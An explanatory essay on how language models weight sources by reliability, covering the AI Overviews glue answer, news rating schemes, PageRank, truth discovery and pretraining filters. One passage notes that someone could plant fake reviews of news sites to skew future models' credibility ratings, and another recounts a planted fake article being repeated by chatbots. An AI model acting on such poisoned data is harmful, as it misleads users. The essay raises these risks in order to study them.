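# Source weighting as a substitute for critical thinking in language models, and whether judging credibility is AI-complete

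## What source weighting is and where it can be applied

Source weighting means giving a claim more or less weight depending on where it comes from. People do this all the time with newspapers, doctors and neighbours. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine-written search answers, learn from text that ranges from encyclopaedias to pranks, and many also look up similarly mixed text when they answer. The simplest remedy is to give less weight to text from poor sources.

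A well-known failure occurred in May 2024, just after Google opened AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States. Futurism's *In Deep Dish* reported that when someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", the answer recommended stirring about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the advice to an eleven-year-old comment on Reddit, a discussion site where almost anyone can post. The commenter, "fucksmith", had written that the glue would add "a little unique flavor".

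A careful reader would have noticed the username, the anonymous forum and the mock-helpful tone. The comment had only eight upvotes, according to a Futurism passage reproduced on downes.ca, so few other users had endorsed it. The reader could also have rejected the comment without knowing anything about its source, because glue is not food.

Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the episode, conceded that some answers had drawn on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums. It also explained another embarrassing answer, to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost no one had asked that before, and almost no page discussed it seriously, but a maker of geological software had republished a satirical piece about it on its website. Google's fixes included limits on satire and on user-generated content. The limit on user-generated content is a crude form of source weighting.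 It would have caught the glue answer but not the rocks answer, which came from a company's own site.

### Learning from text and reading it

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Its training text is a huge corpus split into tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The prediction loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss, and repeats the process with more text.

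The loss measures how well the model predicted the text, not whether the text is true, so a false sentence is as good a target as a true one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web pages about Tim Cook of Apple, which include biographies and also the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore". People adjust for where they are reading, but standard pretraining gives every sample equal importance once the corpus is assembled (Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2023, *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*). A claim that appears on a thousand pages is therefore counted a thousand times, so the default favours whatever people have copied most.

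Reading happens after training, when a finished model answers a question. The model works from its context, which contains the question, any instructions, and often documents that a search system has fetched, a step called retrieval. These documents affect the answer but don't change the model's parameters, so removing one from the context also removes its influence. Pretraining text does change the parameters, and the influence of a single page can't easily be removed from them.

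Many people confused the two in 2024. Reddit users joked about an AI "trained on shitposts", and 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* connected the answer to Google's yearly fee for Reddit's content. But Google described AI Overviews as a model joined to its ranking system and built to show only information that top web results support. If that is right, the glue comment most likely reached the model as a search result in its context, and cleaning the training text would not have kept it out.

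### The weighted loss

Source weighting in training has a simple mathematical form. Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ_d(θ) for the prediction loss on document d (the sum of its token losses), s(d) for the document's source and w for the weight of that source. Training then lowers

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{d} w_{s(d)}\,\ell_d(\theta).$$

In ordinary pretraining, every weight equals 1. *ToReMi* (2025), which weights topics instead of sources, starts with all weights at 1 and then adjusts them.

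A weight of 0 removes a source from training. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) therefore treats data selection as an all-or-nothing form of reweighting, so every developer who filters out pages is already weighting them. A document with a weight of 0.1 affects the parameters a tenth as much as usual, so ten such documents that agree have about the same effect as one ordinary document. A weight of 3 makes a document count as if it had appeared in the training data three times.

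*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that showing text more often is equivalent to multiplying its loss when each training step uses the whole corpus. Real training uses small random batches, and there repetition gives steadier steps and faster progress than upweighting, but with a greater risk that the model overfits the repeated text. *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (2021) notes that multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant has no effect on the optimization. Only the ratios between weights should therefore affect where training ends up, so weights of 0.1 and 1 express the same preference as weights of 1 and 10.

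The effect of down-weighting a source depends on how much other text answers the same question, so a weight of 0.1 does not mean that the model believes the source one time in ten. Suppose that fifty forum pages complete a sentence with a false date, three encyclopaedia pages complete it with the right one, and the model has nothing else to go on. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the weighted shares of the two dates. With equal weights, the false date gets a probability of 50/53, or 94%. With a weight of 0.1 on the forum pages, it still gets 5/8, or 63%, and the right date becomes more likely only when that weight falls below 0.06. Without the encyclopaedia pages, the false date gets all the probability at any weight above zero. This arithmetic is an idealization, because real models train for a limited time and can also pick up differences of style between forums and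 encyclopaedias. Still, it suggests that down-weighting is weakest on obscure questions that only poor sources address, such as the one about eating rocks.

Weighting can change what a model learns from the same data. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate how much of a subject the model sees from how strongly its errors on that subject drive learning. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, varying only the weight given to each subject. Doubling the weight of mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. Larger weights improved mathematics further but eventually reduced general knowledge. Because these weights were set by subject,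 the results are not evidence that giving unreliable websites less weight would make a model more accurate.

### Reliability, credibility, quality and truth

Reliability belongs to a source. It is how often the source's checkable claims turn out true, and ratings by fact-checkers and similar bodies give estimates of it. Credibility belongs to a particular claim from a particular source: how far the claim deserves belief, given what one knows about both. (Researchers often use the word more loosely. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, describe a long tradition that ties credibility to source, message, medium and recipient alike, and then restrict their own study to the source.)

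A particular claim can be more or less credible than its source is in general. A geological software company is presumably a decent source on geological software, but the page on its website about eating rocks deserved no belief. An anonymous forum user who explains how she fixed the latch on her own oven may deserve a good deal of belief, even if most posts on the forum are unreliable. Google defended forums on these grounds, saying they are often a great source of "authentic, first-hand information". A single weight for all of Reddit must therefore be too high for some posts or too low for others.

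Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who makes it, so *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to accuracy and source separately. Each model answered a question with a numerical answer, was told that a named news site had reported a figure, and could then revise its answer. The reported figure was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and it was attributed to one of 132 sites that differed in reliability and popularity, regardless of whether the figure was accurate. The 13 models, with GPT-5 among the newest, performed near chance both at moving more for reliable sites and at moving more for claims that were closer to the truth than their first answer. A site's popularity swayed them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither swayed them much. Newer and larger models were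 better at favoring more accurate claims, but no better at favoring reliable sites.

"Quality" is the most easily misunderstood of these words, because in the building of training corpora it has a technical meaning that sounds like reliability. A quality filter scores documents and removes some or all of those with low scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common method, in which the filter learns to distinguish a chosen set of good documents from ordinary web text, then keeps the web pages that most resemble the chosen set. That resemblance can be superficial. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. Average scores rose under all three filters they tried, and roughly 5% to 7% of the pages, depending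 on the filter, passed the usual threshold only after rewriting. They acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some errors, but it is hard to see how it could have made the pages more truthful. The glue recipe would probably also have scored higher if it had been rewritten in encyclopaedic prose.

### What critical thinking includes besides

Critical thinking is deciding what to believe by examining a claim, the reasons for it and the alternatives to it. The claim's source is one consideration. A critical reader also works out what kind of statement she is reading, such as an assertion, a joke or a quotation of someone else's mistake, and compares it with what she already knows. She asks whether several reports are copies of one, considers what the writer stands to gain and looks elsewhere for evidence, and sometimes she decides that she cannot tell whether the claim is true.

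Source weighting leaves all of this out, and some failures result from what it omits. A few weeks after the glue answer became famous, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) relayed a report by The Verge that AI Overviews was still recommending glue, now citing a Business Insider article about the blunder. AI Overviews had mistaken a report of bad advice for advice, and no sensible weighting scheme would exclude Business Insider for accurately reporting a mistake.

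Google's AI Overviews still sometimes misread good sources. In an analysis for the New York Times, the startup Oumi tested 4,326 Google searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of answers were correct with the Gemini 2 model and 91% after the upgrade to Gemini 3. In one failure, the system found the right tourism website for a question about a river near Goldsboro, North Carolina, but picked the wrong river from it. Google disputes the study, saying the test questions contain errors and do not resemble real searches.

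There are also claims about which no source has any record. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that does not exist. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said the site gets little traffic. According to his account, reprinted in the Namibian Sun, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking in less than a day, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Giving unknown websites a low default weight would help a little here, but it would also mean distrusting every honest small website. Looking for any other trace of the championship would have helped much more.

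A system that judged credibility well on any subject would need broad knowledge and a good grasp of what people mean and want. Computer scientists informally call a task AI-complete when they think it is as hard as building general intelligence, and judging credibility well may be one such task.

### Where a weight can act

Developers can apply a source weight when they choose the training text, during training through labels that the model sees, or at answer time to the documents that the model reads.

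In the choice of training text, the weight is the w in the formula above, and it is very often zero. Whoever sets it must do so before anyone asks a question, so a single weight must cover everything a source has published, and changing it later requires more training. Excluding sources also has a drawback, since a model that has read very little satire may be worse at recognizing it.

Labeling keeps the text and marks its origin. Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of pretraining and left the domain out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. Nobody sets a weight, so the model has to learn what difference a domain makes, and it may not learn anything about reliability. When they replaced the domains with meaningless codes, they concluded from the results that the labels mainly serve to group documents by source.

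A weight applied at answer time can depend on the question, and a developer can change the rule without retraining anything. Google's limits on user-generated content are an example. The model still has to use what it can see about a source, and it doesn't always do so. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents with web addresses attached, from Britannica to a fan-fiction site, and warned them to disregard untrustworthy ones. The models could identify the better sources but often repeated the bad ones anyway.

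It is also not obvious how much weight a given source should lose. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources behind Google's answers. The Decoder reports that Facebook was cited in 5% of the correct answers and 7% of the incorrect ones, so a Facebook citation multiplies the odds of an error by only 1.4. Banning the site would have removed support from far more correct answers than incorrect ones.

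## Estimating how reliable a source is

To choose a weight for a source, a developer needs some idea of how often it is right. Nobody can check every claim on a large website, so people estimate reliability indirectly. They judge a site's editorial habits, count the links that point to it, compare its claims with those of other sites, or ask a language model to rate it.

### Ratings by people

NewsGuard is an American company whose journalists rate news sites. Its customers include firms that advise advertisers and, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), AI companies looking for information they can trust. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria worth a total of 100 points, with no partial credit on any criterion. A site earns 22 points for keeping false or egregiously misleading content below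 a significant level, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for correcting errors, 12.5 for separating news from opinion, and 10 for honest headlines. The other 25 points are for openness about owners, advertising, editors and authors. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60.

NewsGuard gives most of these points for habits that ought to accompany accuracy. A site that failed only the criterion on false content would still score 78, which NewsGuard labels "Generally Credible". That is unlikely, because publishing false content is also a listed reason for failing the 18-point criterion, but a site that failed both would still score 60, just above the cutoff. An anonymous blogger who never made a mistake would lose 17.5 points for hiding who owns, edits and writes the site, and could lose another 12.5 for publishing no corrections, since NewsGuard looks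 for at least one a year.

Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating site that misinformation researchers use heavily, comes closer to counting errors. Its *Methodology* gives each outlet a factual score from 0 (best) to 10. Failed fact checks make up 40% of the score, sourcing and transparency 25% each, and one-sidedness 10%. An outlet gets one point on the fact-check scale for each uncorrected failure in the past five years, up to ten. Because this is a count rather than a rate, a news agency with hundreds of stories a day and a blog with one a week get the same mark for four failures. An obscure outlet may also have a clean record because no fact-checker ever looked at it. Reviewers also read some of each outlet's work, but the required minimum is only ten headlines and five full stories.

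Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes a credibility rating, which gives outlets up to two points for traffic and one for having existed for ten years. A small, new outlet with a "Mixed" factual record and a clear lean to the left or right scores 2, which is "Low" credibility, while a large, old outlet with the same record and lean scores 5, which is "Medium".

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including these two. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The experts mostly agreed on which sites were better than others, but their scores for an individual outlet could differ widely. On a common scale from 0 to 1, Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a panel of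 professional fact-checkers.

Cutoffs also don't carry over from one list to another. Applying NewsGuard's threshold of 60 to the other lists would label as unreliable 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those on another rating company's list. Part of that gap must come from the choice of sites, since the fact-checkers rated only 60 sites, most of them poor.

Lin and colleagues read the general agreement among raters as a sign that the differences between sites may be real. They also built a combined rating for 11,520 domains, which averages out the quirks of individual raters but, as they acknowledge, doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. Raters can also share evidence. Media Bias/Fact Check relies mainly on other organizations' fact checks, and two lists that draw on the same fact checks will agree partly for that reason.

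Ratings also go out of date. NewsGuard gave Fox News a score of 57 in the data that Lin and colleagues collected in 2022. By 2026 the score was 69.5, according to a Wall Street Journal editorial cited in Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism*. A rule that dropped every site below 60 would have excluded Fox News in 2022 but included it in 2026.

The scores are also a political target. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, began investigating NewsGuard in May 2025 and accused it of trying to suppress conservative speech. NewsGuard had given a score of 20 to the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump. The Journal's editorial observed that the ratings don't particularly follow ideology, since the conservative National Review had 92.5 against CNN's 80, and Fox News scored higher than the liberal MS NOW. NewsGuard sued, and the FTC withdrew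 its demand for documents in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). The litigation continues, and an appeals court heard argument on October 6, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (2026).

A more basic limit is coverage. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, its ratings cover more than 35,000 sources, which account for most of the news people read but a tiny part of the web. The company also declines to score satire sites and platforms that publish users' posts with little vetting. Reddit fits the second description, so a developer could not have looked up a score for the source of the glue recipe.

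### Links between sites

Automatic methods can cover far more of the web. The best known is PageRank, which Google's founders devised in the 1990s to rank search results. It treats a link as a vote for the page it points to, and votes from high-scoring pages count for more. A page with several links divides its vote equally among them. If N is the number of pages, L(q) the number of links on page q, and d a constant usually set at 0.85, then the score of page p is

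$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)},$$

where the sum covers every page q that links to p. Each score depends on other scores, so the computation starts with equal scores for all pages and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle. The first term gives every page a small score of its own. TrustRank, a later variant, gives that starting score only to pages that people have checked and found trustworthy, so all other pages must receive their trust through links from them. It relies on the observation that reputable sites seldom link to spam.

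But links mainly measure attention, and people also link to things because they are entertaining or outrageous. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) compared PageRank with an estimate of factual accuracy that the team had developed at Google. Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, the two scores were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 had a PageRank in the top 15% of websites, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The team also checked by hand 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

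Link patterns can still help when combined with other evidence. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a system by other researchers that used links and social media data to identify unreliable domains. The system was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

### How much one source's word should count

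Comparing what sources claim requires a rule for combining their votes. Take a claim that is either true or false and a source of reliability r. Suppose that the source says yes with probability r when the claim is true, and with probability 1 − r when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a yes from this source changes the odds as follows:

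$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{yes})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If several sources are independent, meaning that none derives from another or from a shared origin, their ratios multiply. It is easier to add than to multiply, so statisticians work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. On that scale, a yes adds

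$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

and a no subtracts the same amount. A source with a reliability of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, because its answers are no better than coin flips. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, and a yes from the source becomes a reason to think the answer is no.

For example, if the odds start even, the log-odds are 0. A source of reliability 0.9 says yes, which adds ln 9, or 2.20. Five independent sources of reliability 0.6 say no, and each subtracts ln 1.5, or about 0.41, for a combined 2.03. The total is 0.17, so the probability of yes is 54%. A sixth such source lowers the total to −0.24 and the probability to 44%.

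Now suppose that the six sources copied one another. They amount to a single report of reliability 0.6, so only one of them should be subtracted. The total is then 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79, and yes stands at 86%. The seven pages and their reliability scores are the same in both cases, yet the answer changes from probably no to very probably yes. Everything depends on where the six pages got their information, which a reliability score can't show. (Language models also tend to be swayed by mere repetition, as Schuster and colleagues found.)

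A source's vote gets more weight when a question has many possible answers. Dong and colleagues assume that a source of accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A and otherwise picks one of n false answers at random. The weight of its vote is then ln(nA/(1 − A)), which reduces to the earlier formula when n is 1. With ten false answers, a source of accuracy 0.6 gets a weight of 2.71 instead of 0.41. Two people who guess a stranger's birthplace independently will rarely make the same wrong guess, so their agreement is strong evidence. If both read the wrong birthplace in the same article, their agreement is hardly evidence at all, but the formula would still give it full weight.

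### Truth discovery

These formulas need a value for r, and usually nobody has one. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of claims together. A program collects what many sources say about the same questions and then works through a loop:

1. Give every source the same starting reliability, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, combine the votes and find how probable each answer is.
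3. Rescore each source by the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Return to the second step with the new scores, and stop when they no longer change.

Suppose five websites answer the same twelve yes/no questions. Two of them, Ash and Birch, are always right. Cedar, Dogwood and Elm each get four questions wrong, but never the same ones, so every question has a four-to-one majority for the correct answer. If a program scores each site by how often it agrees with the majority, Ash and Birch get 100% and the others get 67%, which matches their true accuracy. The program can estimate each site's reliability without an answer key because the sites' errors fall on different questions.

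If Cedar, Dogwood and Elm instead take their answers from the same faulty almanac, they are all wrong on the same four questions, and the false answer wins each of those votes three to two. The same scoring then gives the three copiers 100% and the two accurate sites 67%, the reverse of their true accuracies. If every site starts with a reliability of 0.8, the false answers have a probability of 80% after the first round of voting. Rescoring then raises the copiers' reliabilities and lowers those of Ash and Birch, and the false answers reach 99.7% in the second round.

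More rounds can't fix this, because in every round the program scores the sites against answers that the copiers chose. It needs information from outside the loop. If someone had checked six questions by hand, including two of the four disputed ones, Ash and Birch would have started with perfect records and the copiers with 67%. The two accurate sites would then have outvoted the other three.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

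Dong and colleagues applied truth discovery to the web at Google's scale. They defined a site's trustworthiness as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct, which is very close to the earlier definition of reliability. Sixteen extraction programs searched more than two billion web pages and returned 2.8 billion facts in a three-part form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

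Many of these "facts" were extraction errors, which were far more common than errors on the pages. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of uneven quality read the eight pages and return "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times. A simple vote is tied, and a page may look unreliable only because a program misread it. In each round, the team's model therefore estimates whether each page contains the extracted statement, whether the statement is true, and how accurate the page and the extraction program are.

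They tested the results by checking the extracted facts, mainly against Freebase, a public database. Separating the two kinds of error reduced the average squared error of the estimated probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. Setting the starting scores from Freebase, instead of giving every source the same score, helped more, reducing the simple model's error to 0.063 and the fuller model's to 0.054. This gain may be partly overstated, since Freebase supplied both the starting scores and most of the answers used for checking. Still, it fits the almanac example, in which a few checked answers helped more than any number of extra rounds.

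The team's hand check of 100 high-scoring sites is better evidence. Fifteen failed, most because their facts were trivial and none because their facts were false. A site about Hindi films, for instance, can earn an excellent record by repeatedly stating that its films are in Hindi. In a few cases the facts were unrelated to the site's subject or the extraction had gone wrong.

Knowledge-Based Trust also applies only to facts that fit the three-part form. The team had enough of these facts, at least five per site, for 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in the data. Advice about keeping cheese on a pizza doesn't fit the form, and a site could list birth dates correctly while giving dangerous medical advice. Dong and colleagues also wrote that existing methods for detecting copying needed more work before they could be used on billions of web sources. Their system therefore had no general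 protection against widely copied errors, which is where truth discovery is weakest.

### Asking a language model

A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about many publications, and asking the model for a rating costs almost nothing. In the 2025 version of their study, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they had no information about it. The researchers compared the answers with the expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had combined.

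The average rank correlation was 0.50 between the models and the experts, a moderate agreement, and 0.79 between one model and another. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarize descriptions of the sites from their training text, much of which they probably share. If so, the nine models partly repeat one another, like the six copied pages, and a developer would gain less from averaging their ratings than from averaging nine independent ones. Yang and Menczer also warn that someone could manipulate future models' ratings by planting fake reviews of news sites for them to learn from.

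The models often declined to rate unpopular sites, where a developer would most need their help. Only 41% of the sites on the list got a rating from all nine models. Among each company's models, the larger ones declined more often and the smaller ones made more obvious mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

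Seven of the nine models also favored left-leaning sites over right-leaning ones, relative to the experts' ratings. Instructing the models to answer as a political independent reduced this bias and brought all of them somewhat closer to the experts. The experts' ratings are only a benchmark, and any bias in them would distort the comparison.

Those models date from 2024. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), Liao and Cao tested models that read images. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether this was a credible news source. They measured how strongly the model favored "Yes" over "No", in log-odds. For one model with about 7 billion parameters, the log-odds ranged from +6.32 for The New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer, an American gossip tabloid. The order of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with the ratings of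 Media Bias/Fact Check.

That correlation is much higher than 0.50, but the test was easier because it used four highly regarded outlets and four tabloids. With only eight outlets, the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The model still ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the Mirror higher.

Using these log-odds as weights in the Bayesian formula would also be a mistake. A value of +6.32 would correspond to a reliability of 99.8%, or about one false claim in 550. But the number measures how strongly the model leans toward the word "Yes", and Liao and Cao note that its size depends on the wording of the prompt. At best, such numbers can rank outlets. A developer would still have to check a sample of claims to learn how often the outlets at each level are right.

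A model's stated rating of a source may not match how the model uses it. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two fictional sources was more credible, then compared the replies with the source each model followed when the two gave conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model significantly preferred one kind of source when asked about credibility and the opposite kind when choosing between conflicting facts.

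### One score for many subjects

All these methods usually give a whole site one score, which, as with Reddit, can't be accurate for everything on it. A newspaper may be excellent on local politics and careless about medicine. Lin and colleagues concede that quality varies within a domain, and note that poor sites often republish accurate reports from agencies like the Associated Press. Microsoft, which shows NewsGuard's ratings to students, reminds teachers that the Seattle Times' score of 100 covers its opinion pieces as well as its news.

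The obvious solution is to give each source a separate score for each subject. Dong and colleagues built a system that did something like this. At its most detailed, it scored each page separately for each type of fact, so a page could score high on nationalities and low on dates of birth.

But finer scores rest on less evidence. If someone checks 100 claims from a site and divides them evenly among 20 subjects, each subject has only five. A source with a true reliability of 0.6 will get at least four out of five right about a third of the time, and so look as reliable as a 0.8 source. Under the Bayesian formula, scoring it at 0.8 instead of 0.6 more than triples the weight of its vote, from 0.41 to 1.39. The web data was even thinner, with 74% of pages yielding fewer than five facts.

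Dong and colleagues therefore merged small groups of facts into larger ones, for example by combining a page with others from the same website. When all sources started with the same score, merging reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.090. But when the starting scores came from Freebase, the error rose slightly, from 0.054 to 0.059. A sensible rule is to use a site's record on the subject when that record is long enough, and its overall record otherwise.

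Other raters start with individual articles. Ad Fontes Media's analysts score articles and shows for reliability and bias, and the company calculates an outlet's rating as a weighted combination of those scores. This at least reveals how much an outlet's work varies. The approach could be extended to give every article its own score, but Lin and colleagues point out that having professionals check each item is extremely slow and expensive. It would also require judging each article on its content, which source scores are supposed to make unnecessary.

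## Giving poor sources less weight in the training text

A developer with a reliability score for every website could turn those scores into weights for pretraining. Published training recipes usually rely on two blunter tools. A mixture weight sets how often training draws on a whole dataset, such as Wikipedia or a collection of books, while a quality filter works on individual documents. Developers mostly judge both tools by how well the resulting model predicts text or performs on tests, rather than by how often the sources are right.

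### Mixture weights

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a well-documented early example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists five datasets containing 499 billion tokens in total, from which OpenAI drew 300 billion for training. They include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

| Dataset | Share of available tokens | Share of training text | Average number of passes |
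|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of the training text, five times its share. The 3% is rounded, so the last column gives a more precise figure. Training passed over Wikipedia 3.4 times, which is 5.7 times as often as the average token (300/499, or 0.6 times) and 7.7 times as often as filtered Common Crawl.

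Brown and colleagues gave more weight to the datasets they considered better, and accepted a little overfitting in exchange. Their weights were large, but a false claim repeated often enough could still outweigh a true one. In the earlier example, fifty forum pages gave a false date and three encyclopaedia pages gave the right one. If each encyclopaedia page counted 7.7 times as much as a forum page, the false date would still get a probability of 68%.

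Later teams chose weights by experiment. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind did this for its Gopher model. The team fixed Wikipedia at 2% of the training text and computer code at 3%, then tried different ways of dividing the remaining 95% among books, news and two collections of web pages. More books improved the score on one test, and more of one web collection improved it on another. The team chose a split that did well on all the tests.

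*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on a large corpus of openly licensed text, describes a more thorough method. Its developers trained a separate model of 1.7 billion parameters on each source, tested the models, and set the weights by hand, guided by the results. Research papers from arXiv appear six times in the final mixture, and so does Foodista, a recipe site. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, an archive of scientific literature, gets a weight of 0.25, so a sentence from the recipe site counts 24 times as much as a sentence from the archive. The tests measured how much a small model learned from each source, not how reliable the source was, and errors in scanning old books may have lowered the archive's results.

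Mixture weights are also too coarse to separate most good websites from bad ones. *NeoMME* (2026), which describes a model that encodes text and images for uses such as search, lists weights for 58 text datasets. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, gets about 17%, and a collection of English PDFs gets about 7%. Each collection combines pages from many sites. If a hospital and a seller of quack cures both have pages in the same collection, the same weight applies to both.

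Developers can exclude individual sites with a block-list. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe removing pages by web address first. They also removed Wikipedia and arXiv, but only because they expected developers to combine their dataset with separate copies of those sources. Excluding a source from a dataset, which gives it a weight of zero, therefore doesn't always mean that the developers consider it poor.

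### Quality filters

To select web pages for GPT-3's training text, Brown and colleagues built a quality filter of the common kind described earlier. They trained it to distinguish raw Common Crawl from curated text, which came from Wikipedia, books and WebText (the earlier version of WebText2). The filter gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, which was higher the more the page resembled the curated text.

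They then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − s. The random numbers followed a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. With the setting they chose, the probability of keeping a page was

$$P(\text{keep})=\frac{1}{(2-s)^{9}}.$$

The filter that Brown and colleagues used in effect weighted each document according to its score. It always kept a page with a score of 1. The probability of keeping a page was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few that were unlike the curated text.

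As Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) explain in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, OpenAI originally built WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Users of Reddit, which was also the source of the glue recipe, therefore helped define "high quality" for GPT-3.

Newer filters use more elaborate scores. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes an Indian model whose developers sorted pages into low, medium and high quality and kept only the high group. MetaRater, described in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), scores professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a filter that scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any document that falls below the threshold on even one score. This reduced the corpus from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion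 documents. None of these criteria measures truth, though scoring reasoning might catch some bad arguments. A well-written, coherent and complete article with a false central claim could pass all of CuraWeb's tests.

Some filters also fail at the task they were built for. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared three filters for Arabic text with human judgements. On one set of pages, two of the filters had high accuracy but identified none of the good pages. This can happen when good pages are rare. If only 5% of pages are good, a filter that rejects every page is 95% accurate.

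### Testing the GPT-3 filter against factual reliability

OpenAI did not release its filter, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They trained their version on 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books and an open copy of WebText as examples of good text, and on 240 million words from Common Crawl for contrast. The filter used the frequencies of single words and pairs of adjacent words. It distinguished the curated text from Common Crawl with 91.7% accuracy on new documents.

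That figure measures how well the filter recognizes where a document came from. To find out what else affected the scores, the team collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers and analysed 10,000 opinion pieces, estimating the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Compared with pieces about food, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5.

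The filter also gave higher average scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small. For example, a 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share of a county's population went with a one-point increase in the average score. Together, the effects explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. But a developer who used the filter would still unintentionally give less weight, on average, to writers from smaller schools and from poorer, more rural and less-educated areas.

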